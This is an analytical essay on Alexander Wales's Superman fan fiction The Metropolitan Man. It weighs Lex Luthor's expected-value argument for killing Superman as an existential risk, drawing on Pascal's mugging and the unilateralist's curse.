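# The Metropolitan Man: Lex Luthor's Case for Killing Superman as an Existential Risk

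## The story and its background

*The Metropolitan Man* is a novel-length Superman fan fiction by Alexander Wales. He published it online in 13 chapters between 18 May and 25 July 2014, and it runs to about 80,700 words, according to its entry on Fanlore, a wiki about fan works. The story is set in 1934, when Superman has just arrived in Metropolis. Most of it follows Lex Luthor, Superman's archenemy in the comics, and some parts follow the newspaper reporter Lois Lane. Luthor decides that a being nobody can stop is too dangerous to leave alive, however kindly it behaves, so he secretly sets out to kill Superman and eventually succeeds.

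People discussing the story use two terms from outside it. Reviewers on Goodreads' *The Metropolitan Man* page say Luthor sees Superman as an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Some readers take Superman as a stand-in for a superintelligence, an artificial mind far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

### Rational fiction

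The story belongs to rational fiction, a genre in which characters pursue clear goals by explicit reasoning in a world with consistent rules. Fanlore loosely traces the genre to *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a very long fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI. In it, Harry is raised by an adoptive father who is a scientist, and he uses experiments to study magic. Yudkowsky was still writing HPMOR when Wales posted the first chapter of *The Metropolitan Man*. Readers have compared the two ever since, some preferring one and some the other.

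Much of the early discussion of Wales's story took place on r/rational, a Reddit forum for rational fiction. Goodreads reviewer Chaos Mechanica relayed the forum's list of traits common in such stories. Intelligent characters solve problems by using their knowledge and resources inventively, and the reader can follow the reasons for their decisions. The fictional world follows known rules, and a clever solution should resolve the story's problem at the climax. A narrower kind, which the forum calls rationalist fiction, also shows characters working to improve their own reasoning.

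Wales keeps the world of *The Metropolitan Man* about as close to the real one as a Superman story allows. New York has become Metropolis and Chicago has become Gotham. Apart from Superman, Lane, Luthor and the firms they own or work for, almost everything is Depression-era America, with no other heroes and no time travel. Luthor has no fantastic technology either. He made his fortune by developing an industrial lubricant that makes factories run better, and he now employs a quarter of a million people. Chaos Mechanica liked that the period limits him to what a rich man could buy before digital machines or the atomic bomb, whereas the modern Luthor of the comics can hide a crime behind encrypted computers.

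### The plot

HPMOR Podcast's *We Want MoR Superman*, a read-along series that shares a podcast feed with the story's audiobook, introduces the first two chapters by describing a strange man in a shiny suit who appears from nowhere and begins stopping violent crimes. As in the comics, he can fly, see through walls and hear cries for help from as far away as China, and nothing pierces his skin. The fullest published account of the rest of the plot is on TV Tropes, a wiki that catalogues storytelling devices in popular fiction.

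Most of the public sees Superman as its protector. Luthor sees that nobody could stop Superman if he turned on people, and thinks even a thousand-to-one chance of that is far too high. In a recurring nightmare, Luthor stands in an endless line of people whom Superman is killing, calmly and cleanly, one after another, and is the only one who tries to fight.

In public, Luthor poses as Superman's biggest supporter. He has little choice, since Superman might overhear any conversation and an open enemy would not get far with a plot. Luthor secretly and methodically looks for a weakness, but nothing mundane harms Superman. Wales does keep kryptonite, the glowing mineral that is Superman's classic weakness in the comics, but in his version pieces lighter than a gram lose their glow, so a small enough one would be hard to notice.

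Luthor also studies Superman's powers scientifically and cannot make sense of them. He concludes that the X-ray vision cannot use X-rays, so he supposes that it uses unknown "krypto-particles". Only lead blocks it, which physics cannot explain. Superman's body puzzles him more. Luthor knows that evolution can produce similar animals far apart, as with the marsupials of Australia and the mammals of North America, but he cannot believe that another planet produced a handsome man with a strong jaw and blue eyes. He also wonders why something that flies would need legs. Eneasz Brodski, who produced the story's audiobook, told a listener on the HPMOR Podcast site that Wales never establishes where Superman's energy comes from. Brodski guessed that the question did not interest Wales, who was writing about the ethics of such powers.

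Luthor then turns to Lane, the person best placed to observe Superman up close. He builds an orphanage in a slum, partly so that she will come and interview him, and then asks her for small details about Superman that she had not thought worth printing. When she tells him she can't be bought, he offers to get the Equal Rights Amendment out of committee and help find the votes for it. The amendment, a proposed guarantee of equal legal rights for women, had been in Congress since 1923. Instead of bribing politicians, he would let the right ones know that his companies meant to favour women in hiring and make election day a paid holiday, which would give a man who had won his seat by half a percent a reason to support the amendment.

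The scene gives readers who later find Luthor persuasive an early warning about how he persuades people. Lane glances at the ceiling twice in case Superman is listening, and Luthor is pleased to have found someone else who understands that no conversation is private any more. He tells her that women are as capable as men in intellectual work. He may well believe this, but he is also echoing her own articles, and he watches her face in case he has done so too perfectly.

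Lane does end up spying for Luthor, driven by fear of Superman, according to TV Tropes. Superman reminds her of old boyfriends. She has him over for spaghetti and asks him, among other things, whether he needs to eat at all. JDHarper, a commenter in MetaFilter's thread on *The Metropolitan Man* (2023), thought she first responded to him as a woman naturally would after a stranger had scooped her up and flown her through the air, with terror and then very careful friendliness. Superman says he spends every waking second trying not to break the fragile people around him. He presumably means this as reassurance, but he is also describing exactly what she fears.

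Luthor counts sightings of Superman and finds that they drop off during the normal working day, which suggests that Superman has a job, and therefore a name and a civilian life. He compares photographs and identifies Superman as Clark Kent, a reporter. Kent keeps his eyes down and his chin tucked in, while Superman holds his head high. This changes the lines of the face, but the nose is the same. Luthor is baffled that Superman would want to be Clark Kent. When Lane learns that Kent is Superman, she is furious at having missed it for so long.

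Superman wears down over the middle of the book. He has superhuman powers but knows his judgement is only human. He asks Lane whether he is right to hand criminals to the police when the state will execute them, perhaps more painfully than he could himself. He is also unsure about his policy of not interfering with abortions. He doesn't want people to rely on him too much, but Lane thinks he should do more. In chapter 7, "Choices", he faces crimes so brutal that the audiobook opens the chapter with a warning about violence against children and sexual abuse. He talks about Sodom and Gomorrah, and about what share of a city's inhabitants must be wicked for a god to be entitled to destroy it. One listener commenting on HPMOR Podcast's *MM 8* found the speech chilling, in character and even rather sympathetic. Another wondered why he would crack now, when he must have been hearing such things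 all his life. A third plausibly answered that since he went public, people call for him by name and blame him when he doesn't come.

William Calhoun, a crime boss, sets out to enrage Superman. One scheme, meant to goad Superman into killing someone, only causes the deaths of several children whom Calhoun had no reason to want hurt. Even he is appalled, but he keeps trying. When a court acquits him yet again, Superman kills him. The risk that Superman would lose control has now been realized once, after Calhoun worked hard to provoke him.

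Floyd Lawton, whom comics readers know as the assassin Deadshot, murders Martha Kent, Superman's adoptive mother. Superman locks Lawton in a makeshift private prison and brings him food and water.

Luthor doubts Superman's anatomy and correctly reasons that nature could not have produced it. Krypton was a dark planet covered in black water, and its inhabitants looked something like a cross between a spider and an eel. A simulacrum of Jor-El, Superman's father in the comics, appears as a man in a sort of toga against a background of ancient Greece, but this appearance was chosen for human viewers. The ship that Jor-El sent out scanned the Earth and then built Clark, an artificial being made to fit in, so strictly speaking he is not the last Kryptonian. TV Tropes contributors remark that this makes him more human than most other versions of the character, understandably, since everything about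 him came from a survey of human beings. Luthor's correct inference about Superman's origin does not help him predict what Superman will do.

The last two scenes take place at Luthor Manor. In the first, Superman comes to Luthor and proves much sharper than he has seemed earlier in the book. He has thought over his killing of Calhoun for what felt to him like three days but was less than a second of ordinary time, and he now intends to use his powers fully. He offers to work with Luthor for the good of humanity. This act of mercy gives Luthor the chance he needs, and Luthor kills him.

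In the second scene, Lane confronts Luthor. She has worked out how he manipulated events and bitterly regrets her own part. She holds him responsible for hundreds of deaths but admits that nothing will happen to him because she has no proof. She also tells him he should have taken the offer, and he half agrees. He goes free and uses Superman's technology for his own ends. Lawton, injured and still locked up, is left to die slowly because the only person who brought him food and water is gone.

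### Which deaths Luthor caused

Judging Luthor depends partly on how much of this he arranged, and the published summaries are clear about some of it. He killed Superman himself. TV Tropes also lists Martha Kent's death among his crimes. Lawton killed her, and Luthor set it up.

Luthor's connection to Calhoun is less clear. He outwardly opposes Calhoun and even tries to stop his campaign of harassment. The same TV Tropes entry contrasts this with the Luthor of the comics, who loves to taunt Superman, but adds that Wales's Luthor was only more subtle about it. This seems to hint that Luthor was behind the provocations, as does Lane's later discovery of how thoroughly he had manipulated things, but the entry doesn't say that he gave Calhoun orders. The children died in a scheme of Calhoun's, and it is safest to say that Luthor benefited from the scheme and may have encouraged it.

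Calhoun's death is the best evidence in the book that Superman can be driven to kill. But if Luthor drove him to it, the death is much weaker evidence of how Superman would behave if left alone. The victims TV Tropes mentions individually (Calhoun, several children, Martha Kent, Superman, Lawton) are far fewer than the hundreds Lane blames on Luthor, so most of the dead must be people the summary never mentions. Whatever the exact division between orders and opportunism, Luthor's campaign killed as many people as a large disaster before Superman had threatened humanity at all.

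### Reception

The story did well for a piece of fan fiction. According to Fanlore, more than 1,000 readers marked it as a favourite on fanfiction.net, where it received more than 500 reviews. By February 2026 it had 1,014 ratings on Goodreads, with an average of about 4.2 out of 5, and 83% were four or five stars. Most of the raters went looking for a rational Superman story, so the average is probably somewhat higher than it would be among general readers.

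Brodski's audiobook, which has several voices, music and sound effects, reached its last chapter on 14 June 2017 and lasts seven and a half hours. In HPMOR Podcast's *(MM4) Production Notes* he sympathised with nearly everyone, wanted both sides to win and called the story tragic however it ended, though he considered Luthor "still mostly evil". By HPMOR Podcast's *(MM17) Production Notes* (2017) he was torn about the ending. He chose "Handlebars" by Flobots to open and close the episodes. The song is about a boy who starts out bragging about his bicycle and finishes bragging that he can end the world, and Brodski left listeners to decide whether the boy is Luthor or Superman.

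The ending divided readers more than anything else in the book. Some called it bleak and believable. One reviewer quoted on Fanlore liked that Luthor wins by luck, since a million things could have gone differently and left Superman unharmed. This is unusual praise because a clever solution at the climax is expected in this genre. A TV Tropes reviewer, in *An Amazing Fic*, thought this the best Luthor anywhere but hated the ending, because a Superman who can think for three days in under a second should have seen the trap. On Goodreads, a reader named Eric found Lane irrational because she despises Superman for agonising over the people he can't save, then berates him for not saving more. Another, Alistair, read the story as an accidental study of how conspiracy theorists think.

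In February 2015, about seven months after the last chapter, Wales published a blog post, "The Metropolitan Man: Post Mortem", which Fanlore describes as his examination of the story's strengths and weaknesses. A common complaint is that the story sides with Luthor. The TV Tropes reviewer felt that, as the story stands, its author seems to approve of him, and Chaos Mechanica also thought the book had taken his side. A fan on a different site asked why everyone treats Luthor as the bad guy. The short summary Wales attached to the story introduces Luthor as "the villain protagonist", but a writer can call a man a villain and still give him the better argument, and Wales gave Luthor a lot of room to argue his case.

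## Luthor's argument for killing Superman

Luthor's case doesn't require Superman to be wicked. It has five premises:

1. Superman could kill everyone on Earth.
2. Nobody could stop him.
3. The chance that he will do it is small but not negligible.
4. The loss would be so great that even a small chance of it outweighs the good he does.
5. It is possible to kill him.

Luthor concludes that somebody should kill Superman. The first two premises concern what Superman can do, so they hold even if he is kind. JDHarper made a similar point on MetaFilter, saying that this Superman tries to be the best person he can, but the gap in power makes him a threat anyway.

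The fourth premise depends on expected value, which is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In a passage that TV Tropes quotes to illustrate Luthor's biggest worry, the speaker supposes a thousand-to-one chance that Superman kills everyone and works out "an average of two million dead". The world of 1934 held about two billion people, so the sum is:

1/1,000 × 2,000,000,000 deaths + 999/1,000 × 0 deaths = 2,000,000 expected deaths

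The figure of two million deaths is an average over two outcomes. There is a 1-in-1,000 chance that everyone dies. Otherwise nobody does, and Luthor has killed someone who was never going to exterminate anyone. That alone doesn't make his reasoning bad. It can be sensible for a family to insure its house against a 1-in-1,000 fire, even though it will probably never get the money back. But Luthor's plan would kill Superman and lead to the deaths of everyone Superman would have rescued, so his numbers need closer checking than a family's decision to buy insurance.

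### Whether he could, and whether anyone could stop him

The first premise mostly holds, though killing two billion people would take time. In Luthor's nightmare, Superman kills people one at a time. At one a second he would need about 63 years, and at a thousand a second about 23 days. He could presumably kill faster by wrecking harvests and ports so that the survivors starve. Even so, he would probably have to keep wanting everyone dead for days or weeks, which a fit of temper doesn't explain.

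Superman could also ruin humanity's future without killing everyone. Maja, a reviewer on Goodreads, worried that he might decide to rule the world. A tyrant nobody could ever remove would be an existential risk too. Luthor counts only deaths, so his figure is too low in this respect.

The second premise seems to conflict with the fifth, because if nobody can stop Superman, it is unclear how anybody could kill him. Both can be true only if somebody could kill him now, while he is friendly and off his guard, but nobody could stop him once he had turned on people. In that case Luthor has a reason to hurry, since by the time he had conclusive evidence against Superman, it would be too late to act on it.

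Once Luthor has kryptonite, it is no longer quite true that nobody could stop Superman, and Luthor could keep the weapon ready without using it. Luthor might answer that a hostile Superman would kill him from a distance before he could reach it. That is a good answer while Luthor has the only kryptonite, but it would be weaker if a dozen governments each had a piece.

### Where the thousand-to-one comes from

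The speaker in the quoted passage says "if the odds are a thousand to one", but offers no measurement of the odds. The number of expected deaths depends directly on that assumption. It is 20 million if the chance is 1 in 100, 2,000 if it is 1 in a million, and two if it is 1 in a billion.

Some readers doubt Luthor's motives. In a comment on TV Tropes, trekie140 preferred a Luthor who simply hates Superman, and called the fear of Superman going rogue a rationalization. A Goodreads reviewer noticed on a second reading that Luthor had done no notable philanthropy before Superman arrived, although he could have worked on preventing many deaths during the Depression. Bad motives are a reason to be suspicious of an argument whose most important number has no source, though they don't make the argument wrong.

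A more respectable method can produce a figure like Luthor's. Schneier (2009), in *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events*, reproduced the abstract of "Probing the Improbable" by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. They argue that an expert's calculation of the probability of a disaster holds only if the expert's argument is sound. If the argument is more likely to be flawed than the disaster is to happen, the estimate is suspect. Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the Earth.

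Suppose, then, that a friend of Superman's points to his upbringing and his gentleness, and puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that this reasoning has a 1-in-100 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10. All three figures are illustrations. The total risk is:

0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001

This is Luthor's 1 in 1,000, and the friend's one in a billion has made no visible difference to it.

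This kind of argument is also far too easy to make. Rob Adams, a commenter on Schneier's post, used the same method to show that nobody should drop a pencil. He invented the "pencilet", a theory that a pencil hitting the ground fast enough turns all matter into pencil. He assumed a 1-in-10,000 chance that physicists were wrong to reject the theory, and a 1-in-10 chance that it was true if they were. With six billion people alive, he said, the expected deaths were in the millions, but his figures give 60,000.

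Another commenter there, Randall, pointed out that a flaw in a proof that something is safe doesn't make the danger likely. The result of the Superman calculation depends heavily on an unsupported 1-in-10 chance of catastrophe if the friend is wrong. A third commenter, Carlo Graziani, distinguished risks like earthquakes and meteors, for which there are at least some data, from risks that someone has merely imagined. He argued that without data, a calculation leaves people as uncertain as they were before it.

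Superman falls between the meteor and the pencilet. No one has seen a Superman exterminate a planet, but he exists, people have seen his powers, and much weaker rulers have killed enormous numbers of people. He could cause the catastrophe without any new physics if he changed his mind. These facts are enough to reject a probability of one in a billion, but they don't help anyone choose between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The expected deaths are two million at the first figure and 20,000 at the second.

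### What good behaviour shows

Superman has spent months rescuing people without trying to exterminate anybody, but this is only weak evidence against Luthor's argument. If Superman has the same chance, q, of turning on humanity each day, independently of the days before, the chance of 365 harmless days in a row is (1 − q)^365. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives the highest daily risk that a harmless year leaves open at 95% confidence, which is about 3/365, or 0.8%. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three: if something never happened in n trials, its chance per trial could still be as high as about 3/n.

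A daily risk of 0.8% would mean a 95% chance of catastrophe within a year. To lower the bound on the risk to 1 in 1,000 per year, Luthor would need about 3,000 harmless years. Counting hours instead of days would lower the bound for each trial but not the bound for the year.

Once Luthor works out that Superman is Clark Kent, he has a longer record of Superman's behavior to use. If Kent is 25 (an assumed age) and has never tried to wipe anyone out, the same method gives an upper limit of about 11% on the yearly risk. Even that limit holds only if his earlier life is a fair guide to his much harder life as Superman.

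None of this shows that Superman is dangerous. The same arithmetic applies to a neighbour who has gone a year without murdering anyone, but people don't worry about the neighbour because they have met many others and know what neighbours are generally like. They have met only one Superman, and his record can't replace that missing background knowledge, so most of the estimate still has to come from a judgement of his character.

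The story offers evidence on both sides about whether Superman will one day exterminate humanity. He kills Calhoun, but he imprisons Lawton, who murdered his mother, when he could have killed him in an instant. A common way to weigh such evidence is to ask how much more likely it would be if the danger were real than if it weren't. If killing Calhoun is five times more likely from a Superman who will exterminate humanity than from one who won't, Luthor's estimate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 200. If sparing Lawton is five times more likely from a Superman who won't, the estimate falls back to 1 in 1,000. These ratios are invented, but evidence this ambiguous is unlikely to move the estimate by a factor of a thousand either way.

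Calhoun's death is mainly evidence about revenge. Many otherwise decent people might kill a man who had tormented them if they had the power, but few of them would go on to kill two billion strangers.

Superman's talk in chapter 7 about when a god may destroy a wicked city is more worrying, because a calm person could act on it. A listener commenting on HPMOR Podcast pointed out that a few thousand dollars given to a well-chosen charity can save a life, so anyone who buys a new car is putting the car ahead of several lives. The listener thought almost everyone is a horrible person by Superman's standard. In Genesis, ten righteous people would have been enough to save Sodom, and a judge that strict might struggle to find ten anywhere. Still, Superman is speaking after crimes that would shake anyone, and he doesn't destroy a city. The speech is a reason to raise the estimate somewhat, though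 nobody could say by how much.

### Lives saved against lives risked

Brodski, the audiobook's producer, told a listener on HPMOR Podcast that one of the book's questions is how to weigh the risk of genocide against the benefits Superman brings. Suppose he saves 100 lives a day, again as an illustration. That is 36,500 a year, and he would need about 55 years to save two million people. The answer changes quickly with the size of the risk:

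| Chance that he kills everyone | Expected deaths | Time to save as many at 100 a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 20 million | 548 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 million | 55 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20,000 | 200 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,000 | 20 days |

Luthor also doesn't specify what period his 1 in 1,000 risk covers. If it covers Superman's whole career, the lives Superman saves over a long career would roughly offset the expected deaths. If it is an annual risk, he has to save almost 5,500 people a day to offset them.

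A Goodreads reviewer suggested steering Superman's efforts so that he saves more lives than his existence puts at risk. In his notes on chapter 4 for HPMOR Podcast, Brodski called punching criminals a terrible misuse of superpowers. But he also saw why Superman might stick to it: people who try to build a utopia can end up killing 20 million, while stopping murders rarely brings down a civilization. A more ambitious Superman might therefore save more people but also be more dangerous. One podcast listener thought Superman might be right to take time off so that he didn't burn out. Some people would die because he was resting, but he might be less likely to break down.

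The same Goodreads reviewer doubted that any number of rescues could be enough with humanity's future at stake. If the loss from extinction includes everyone who would have been born later, and that is ten trillion people (another assumed figure), a 1-in-1,000 risk of extinction means an expected loss of ten billion lives. At 100 rescues a day, Superman would need about 274,000 years to save that many people.

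But Luthor leaves out the future generations Superman might save by preventing a war or deflecting an asteroid that would otherwise wipe out humanity. Randall made the equivalent point about the collider on Schneier's blog, arguing that its physics might one day lead to a technology people need to survive. If humanity has a 1% chance of dying out from other causes and Superman would cut that by a tenth, he removes exactly as much risk as Luthor says he adds. Once future generations dominate the calculation, daily rescues hardly matter, and the decision depends on whether humanity is more likely to survive with Superman or without him.

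### Pascal's mugging

If the stakes are large enough, expected-value reasoning can justify almost anything. Yudkowsky, the author of HPMOR, named this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger demands someone's wallet and threatens to use secret powers to kill an astronomical number of people if he doesn't get it. The victim doesn't believe him but can't put the chance at exactly zero. However small the chance is, the mugger can name a death toll large enough to make handing over the wallet seem worthwhile. The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is infinite. Graziani brought up the same wager against people who worried about the collider.

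Luthor's reasoning seems to justify killing many innocent people. With ten trillion future people at stake, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10,000 lives, which on paper is enough to justify killing one innocent person. Plenty of inventive people might carry a risk that small. The same reasoning would have supported killing Leo Szilard, who filed a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934.

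Luthor can fairly reply that a chance of 1 in 1,000 isn't tiny, and that people routinely pay to avoid risks of that size. Unlike the mugger, he can't inflate the stakes at will, because the number of people alive is fixed. Ignoring every risk below some cutoff would also be unsafe. A thousand independent beings, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending the world, would together have a 63% chance of doing it.

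The reply works only if there is some support for the 1 in 1,000 figure. If Luthor had to lower it to one in a billion and count trillions of unborn people to make up the difference, he would be making the mugger's argument.

### How an attempt can raise the risk

The fifth premise says that killing Superman is possible, which is much weaker than what Luthor needs. An attempt might fail, and a Superman who has just survived one might be more dangerous than before. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if everyone leaves him alone, s the chance that an attempt succeeds, and r the chance that a failed attempt provokes the catastrophe. The attempt fails with probability 1 − s, so it reduces the risk only when:

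(1 − s)r < p

With Luthor's p of 0.001 and an assumed r of 0.1, 1 − s must be below 0.01, so the attempt needs a better than 99% chance of success. The threshold is 90% if r is 0.01 and 99.8% if r is 0.5. For a given r, a smaller p raises the required chance of success, which is a problem for Luthor's argument because it relies on a small p.

The required chance of success is actually slightly above 99%, because a failed attempt that doesn't provoke Superman leaves the original risk in place. Counting the people he would rescue raises it by more. If he would otherwise save 100 people a day for 50 years, killing him would lead to about 1.8 million deaths, nearly as many as the two million expected deaths it would prevent. With r still at 0.1, the attempt would then need a better than 99.9% chance of success to prevent more expected deaths than it causes.

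This does support Luthor's patience. If the 1-in-1,000 risk is spread evenly over 50 years, each year of waiting adds about 40,000 expected deaths. If a year of research raises his chance of success from 90% to 99%, the expected deaths from a provoked catastrophe fall from 20 million to 2 million, a reduction far larger than the number added by the delay.

Luthor probably never had close to a 99% chance of success, since the reader quoted on Fanlore attributed much of his victory to luck. If his chance was actually 50% and r was 0.1, the attempt raised the risk of catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, and expected deaths from two million to 100 million.

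Luthor's best defence is that r may be much lower than 0.1. People in the story try to hurt Superman in many ways, including, according to TV Tropes, through his eyes, and he doesn't respond by attacking humanity. But those attacks never had much chance of killing him, so they are weak evidence of how he would react to one that nearly did. Calhoun's death, which followed long provocation, should also raise r more than p. If the attempt had an even chance of success, r would have to be below 1 in 500 for it to make anyone safer.

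## Acting alone and in secret

Even if all of Luthor's numbers were right, he could still be the wrong person to act on them. He decides for two billion people, most of whom see Superman as their protector, and he makes sure that none of them gets a say. This is unilateral action, in which one party does something that affects everyone without the others' consent.

### The unilateralist's curse

People with good intentions can do harm just because there are many of them. Suppose that 20 people could each take some step that would affect everyone, that the step is a bad idea, and that each person independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to take it. It takes only one of them to go ahead. The chance that at least one does is:

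1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 ≈ 0.64

So a group whose members are each right 95% of the time will do the harmful thing nearly two times out of three. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. When many well-meaning parties can each act alone, the act is more likely to happen than their combined judgement warrants, even if none of them is careless. They compare it to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

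The curse is weak for plainly terrible ideas, because hardly anyone mistakes them for good ones. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each person's estimate is the true value of the act plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, the chance that at least one of four people goes ahead is about 50%. If it is −2, the chance is only about 9%. Killing Superman could easily fall in the range where the curse is strong, because the lives he saves may roughly offset the lives he puts at risk, and a modest error could then change someone's conclusion.

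One of the paper's historical cases resembles Luthor's. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off an explosive chain reaction, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and started Britain's bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat, and he left the Manhattan Project. Once Luthor has killed Superman, he can't withdraw as Rotblat did, because he can't bring Superman back.

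### Ways of holding back

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone hold back just enough to cancel the curse. The simplest way to start is to share evidence and reasoning with the others. Luthor has a decent excuse for not doing this, because a public debate about killing Superman would warn Superman. Bostrom and colleagues accept that disclosure can itself be dangerous.

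The excuse doesn't justify much, though. Luthor recruits Lane, and whoever makes the thousand-to-one argument in the story makes it to somebody. Superman can't see through lead, so a few trusted people could have passed notes under a lead cover. Luthor seems willing to talk to people he can use, but he doesn't consult anyone who could overrule him.

He could also have discounted his own opinion, without talking to anyone. A careful bidder at an auction bids low because winning may mean having overpaid. Similarly, someone thinking of acting alone can ask what it would mean if nobody else were in favour. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains this reasoning. Suppose five people start with even odds that an act is good, and each forms a private impression that is right 75% of the time. One of them thinks the act is good. Her choice matters only if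 the other four all hold back. If they hold back because they think the act is bad, the chance that she is right is under 4%.

So she should do nothing. But the other four can reason the same way, in which case she can't infer what they think from their inaction and should trust her own impression. One stable solution is for people who favour the act to go ahead only some of the time. If there are 15 people and a harmful act is no worse than a missed good one, each should act on a favourable impression about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, a harmful act then happens 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows their first impression. A majority vote would reduce that to below 2%.

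A Luthor who reasoned like this would notice that nobody else seems to be trying to kill Superman for humanity's sake, and would wonder why. Perhaps nobody else has thought it through, or many people have and decided against it.

The remaining option, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought", is to let others decide while continuing to disagree with them. A person could do this by obeying the law, by holding a majority vote or, if a vote is impossible, by imagining one and abiding by the likely result. Luthor would presumably lose a public vote. He could fairly object that the public hasn't seen his evidence, and the paper leaves open whether the voters should be everyone affected, everyone competent to judge or only those able to act. Lane comes closest in the book to being an informed voter, since she knows Superman well and fears him enough to spy on him.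 She thinks Luthor should have accepted Superman's offer.

### Whether the curse applies to him

The unilateralist's curse applies only when several people could each act alone. If Luthor is the only person who could kill Superman, the chance of a mistake is the chance that Luthor is wrong. A Goodreads reviewer complained that nobody else in the story comes close to finding Superman's weakness, but also that Luthor's method was simple enough for any mobster. If any mobster could have done it, there were many potential killers, though few of them would have been acting for humanity's sake.

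Counting only the people who already have a weapon would be misleading anyway. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to act because they judged the act wrong and never sought the means. Luthor may be the only person with kryptonite partly because governments and other rich men chose not to look for any, and they should be counted too.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that society usually keeps the curse under control. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should send it on for testing, because the later stages exist to catch them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, new technologies (including future AI) and badly regulated areas. His examples include leaded petrol in the 1920s, when governments had no efficient way to catch a dangerous pollutant. Luthor's plot against an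 alien in 1934 is almost completely unregulated. Nobody will review his plan and send it back for more work, so he has to be much more careful than an ordinary inventor.

Luthor would say that waiting can be irreversible too, since humanity couldn't recover from extinction. That's true, but he can usually wait another month and still kill Superman, whereas he can't undo the killing.

People who act alone are sometimes right. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, argues that people are already too reluctant to break ranks, and its examples include Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov. It also quotes an early draft of *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), which admitted that the principle of conformity might have told Galileo to give up. The published version discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret papers about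 the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas reply to such examples that people may remember the successes better than the failures.

These examples don't help Luthor much. Schindler and Tubman rescued people from harm that was already happening. Ellsberg put his evidence in front of the public so that others could judge it. Petrov, a Soviet officer, is famous for declining to treat a missile warning as a real attack. A commenter under the LessWrong post suggested a closer comparison with assassinations of important people, and said they would have preferred the victim to live in every case that came to mind.

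Superman answers to nobody either, as Calhoun and Lawton found out. According to TV Tropes, he asks other people for guidance, but their weaknesses and vices lead them to do him more harm than good. Brodski is impatient with crime-fighting, but he wrote in his HPMOR Podcast notes that he didn't want "some god-being imposing his ethics on us". That is a good reason to want some control over Superman, but a poor reason to leave the decision to Luthor, whom nobody controls either.

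### The people he used

The hundreds of deaths that Lane blames on Luthor count for little in his calculation. Five hundred deaths are 0.025% of the expected toll of two million, so a campaign that lowered that toll by slightly more than 0.025% would, in expectation, save more lives than it took.

But Luthor's campaign may well have raised the expected death toll. If Martha Kent's murder, and whatever part Luthor had in the other provocations, raised the chance of catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, that would have added two million expected deaths. Someone who sincerely thought Superman might snap would be very careful not to have Superman's mother killed. One Goodreads reviewer observed that Lane takes responsibility for keeping Superman emotionally stable. That was probably the most useful thing she did, and Luthor was undoing it while collecting her reports.

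Many people would object to Luthor's actions even if the calculation supported them. Killing Superman looks a little like self-defence because he is the source of the danger, although he may never attack. But Martha Kent threatened nobody, and Luthor set up her death, presumably for its effect on her son.

A moral theory based only on consequences can also forbid this. Bostrom and colleagues mention rule consequentialism, which judges acts by the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. A rule allowing anyone to kill bystanders based on a private 1-in-1,000 estimate would have dreadful results, because most people who made such estimates would get them wrong.

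Lane's case is less clear-cut. She chose to spy, and her fear was her own. But she agreed only to supply information about Superman, and her regret once she understood the whole scheme suggests she would have refused if Luthor had told her what the information was for.

### Fear or resentment

Luthor's fear looks genuine. People don't have nightmares to impress an audience, though his is rather flattering, since nobody else in it fights back.

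Luthor's actions afterwards are harder to explain as fear for humanity. The technology he takes for his own ends presumably includes the ship that built Superman. If nobody should have power that others can't check, Luthor shouldn't have the ship. Someone worried only about humanity would destroy it, or at least give control of it to people who could overrule him.

The TV Tropes commenter who preferred a hateful Luthor quoted a speech in which Luthor sees in Superman "the end of our potential". A person could sincerely feel that on humanity's behalf, but it is an objection to Superman's superiority and would apply equally if he were perfectly safe.

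Luthor's motive affects how far anyone should trust his estimate of the odds that Superman will turn on people, though not the odds themselves. Bostrom and colleagues assume that people are as likely to guess too high as too low. In their model, when the true value of an act is −1, an unbiased person wrongly approves of it about 16% of the time. If resentment adds half a point to the estimate, that rises to 31%. If Luthor is acting mainly out of envy, the envy is enough to explain what he did, without a theory of well-meaning error.

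One way to tell whether someone is driven by fear or resentment is to offer them a way to remove the danger without killing their enemy. Superman comes close to doing this at Luthor Manor.

### Superman's last offer

Superman offers to work with Luthor for the good of humanity, but he doesn't provide a credible commitment, which is a promise others can rely on because the person making it either couldn't break it or would lose too much by breaking it. Superman could break his promise whenever he liked, and no court or army could punish him for it.

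Superman's decision to come and talk is still good evidence that he means well that day, because he could presumably have killed Luthor before Luthor knew anyone was there. TV Tropes calls the offer an act of mercy, which suggests that Superman already knows some of what Luthor has done. If he knows about his mother and wants a partnership anyway, he has extraordinary self-control. If he doesn't know, Luthor has a private reason to fear the partnership, because Superman might find out.

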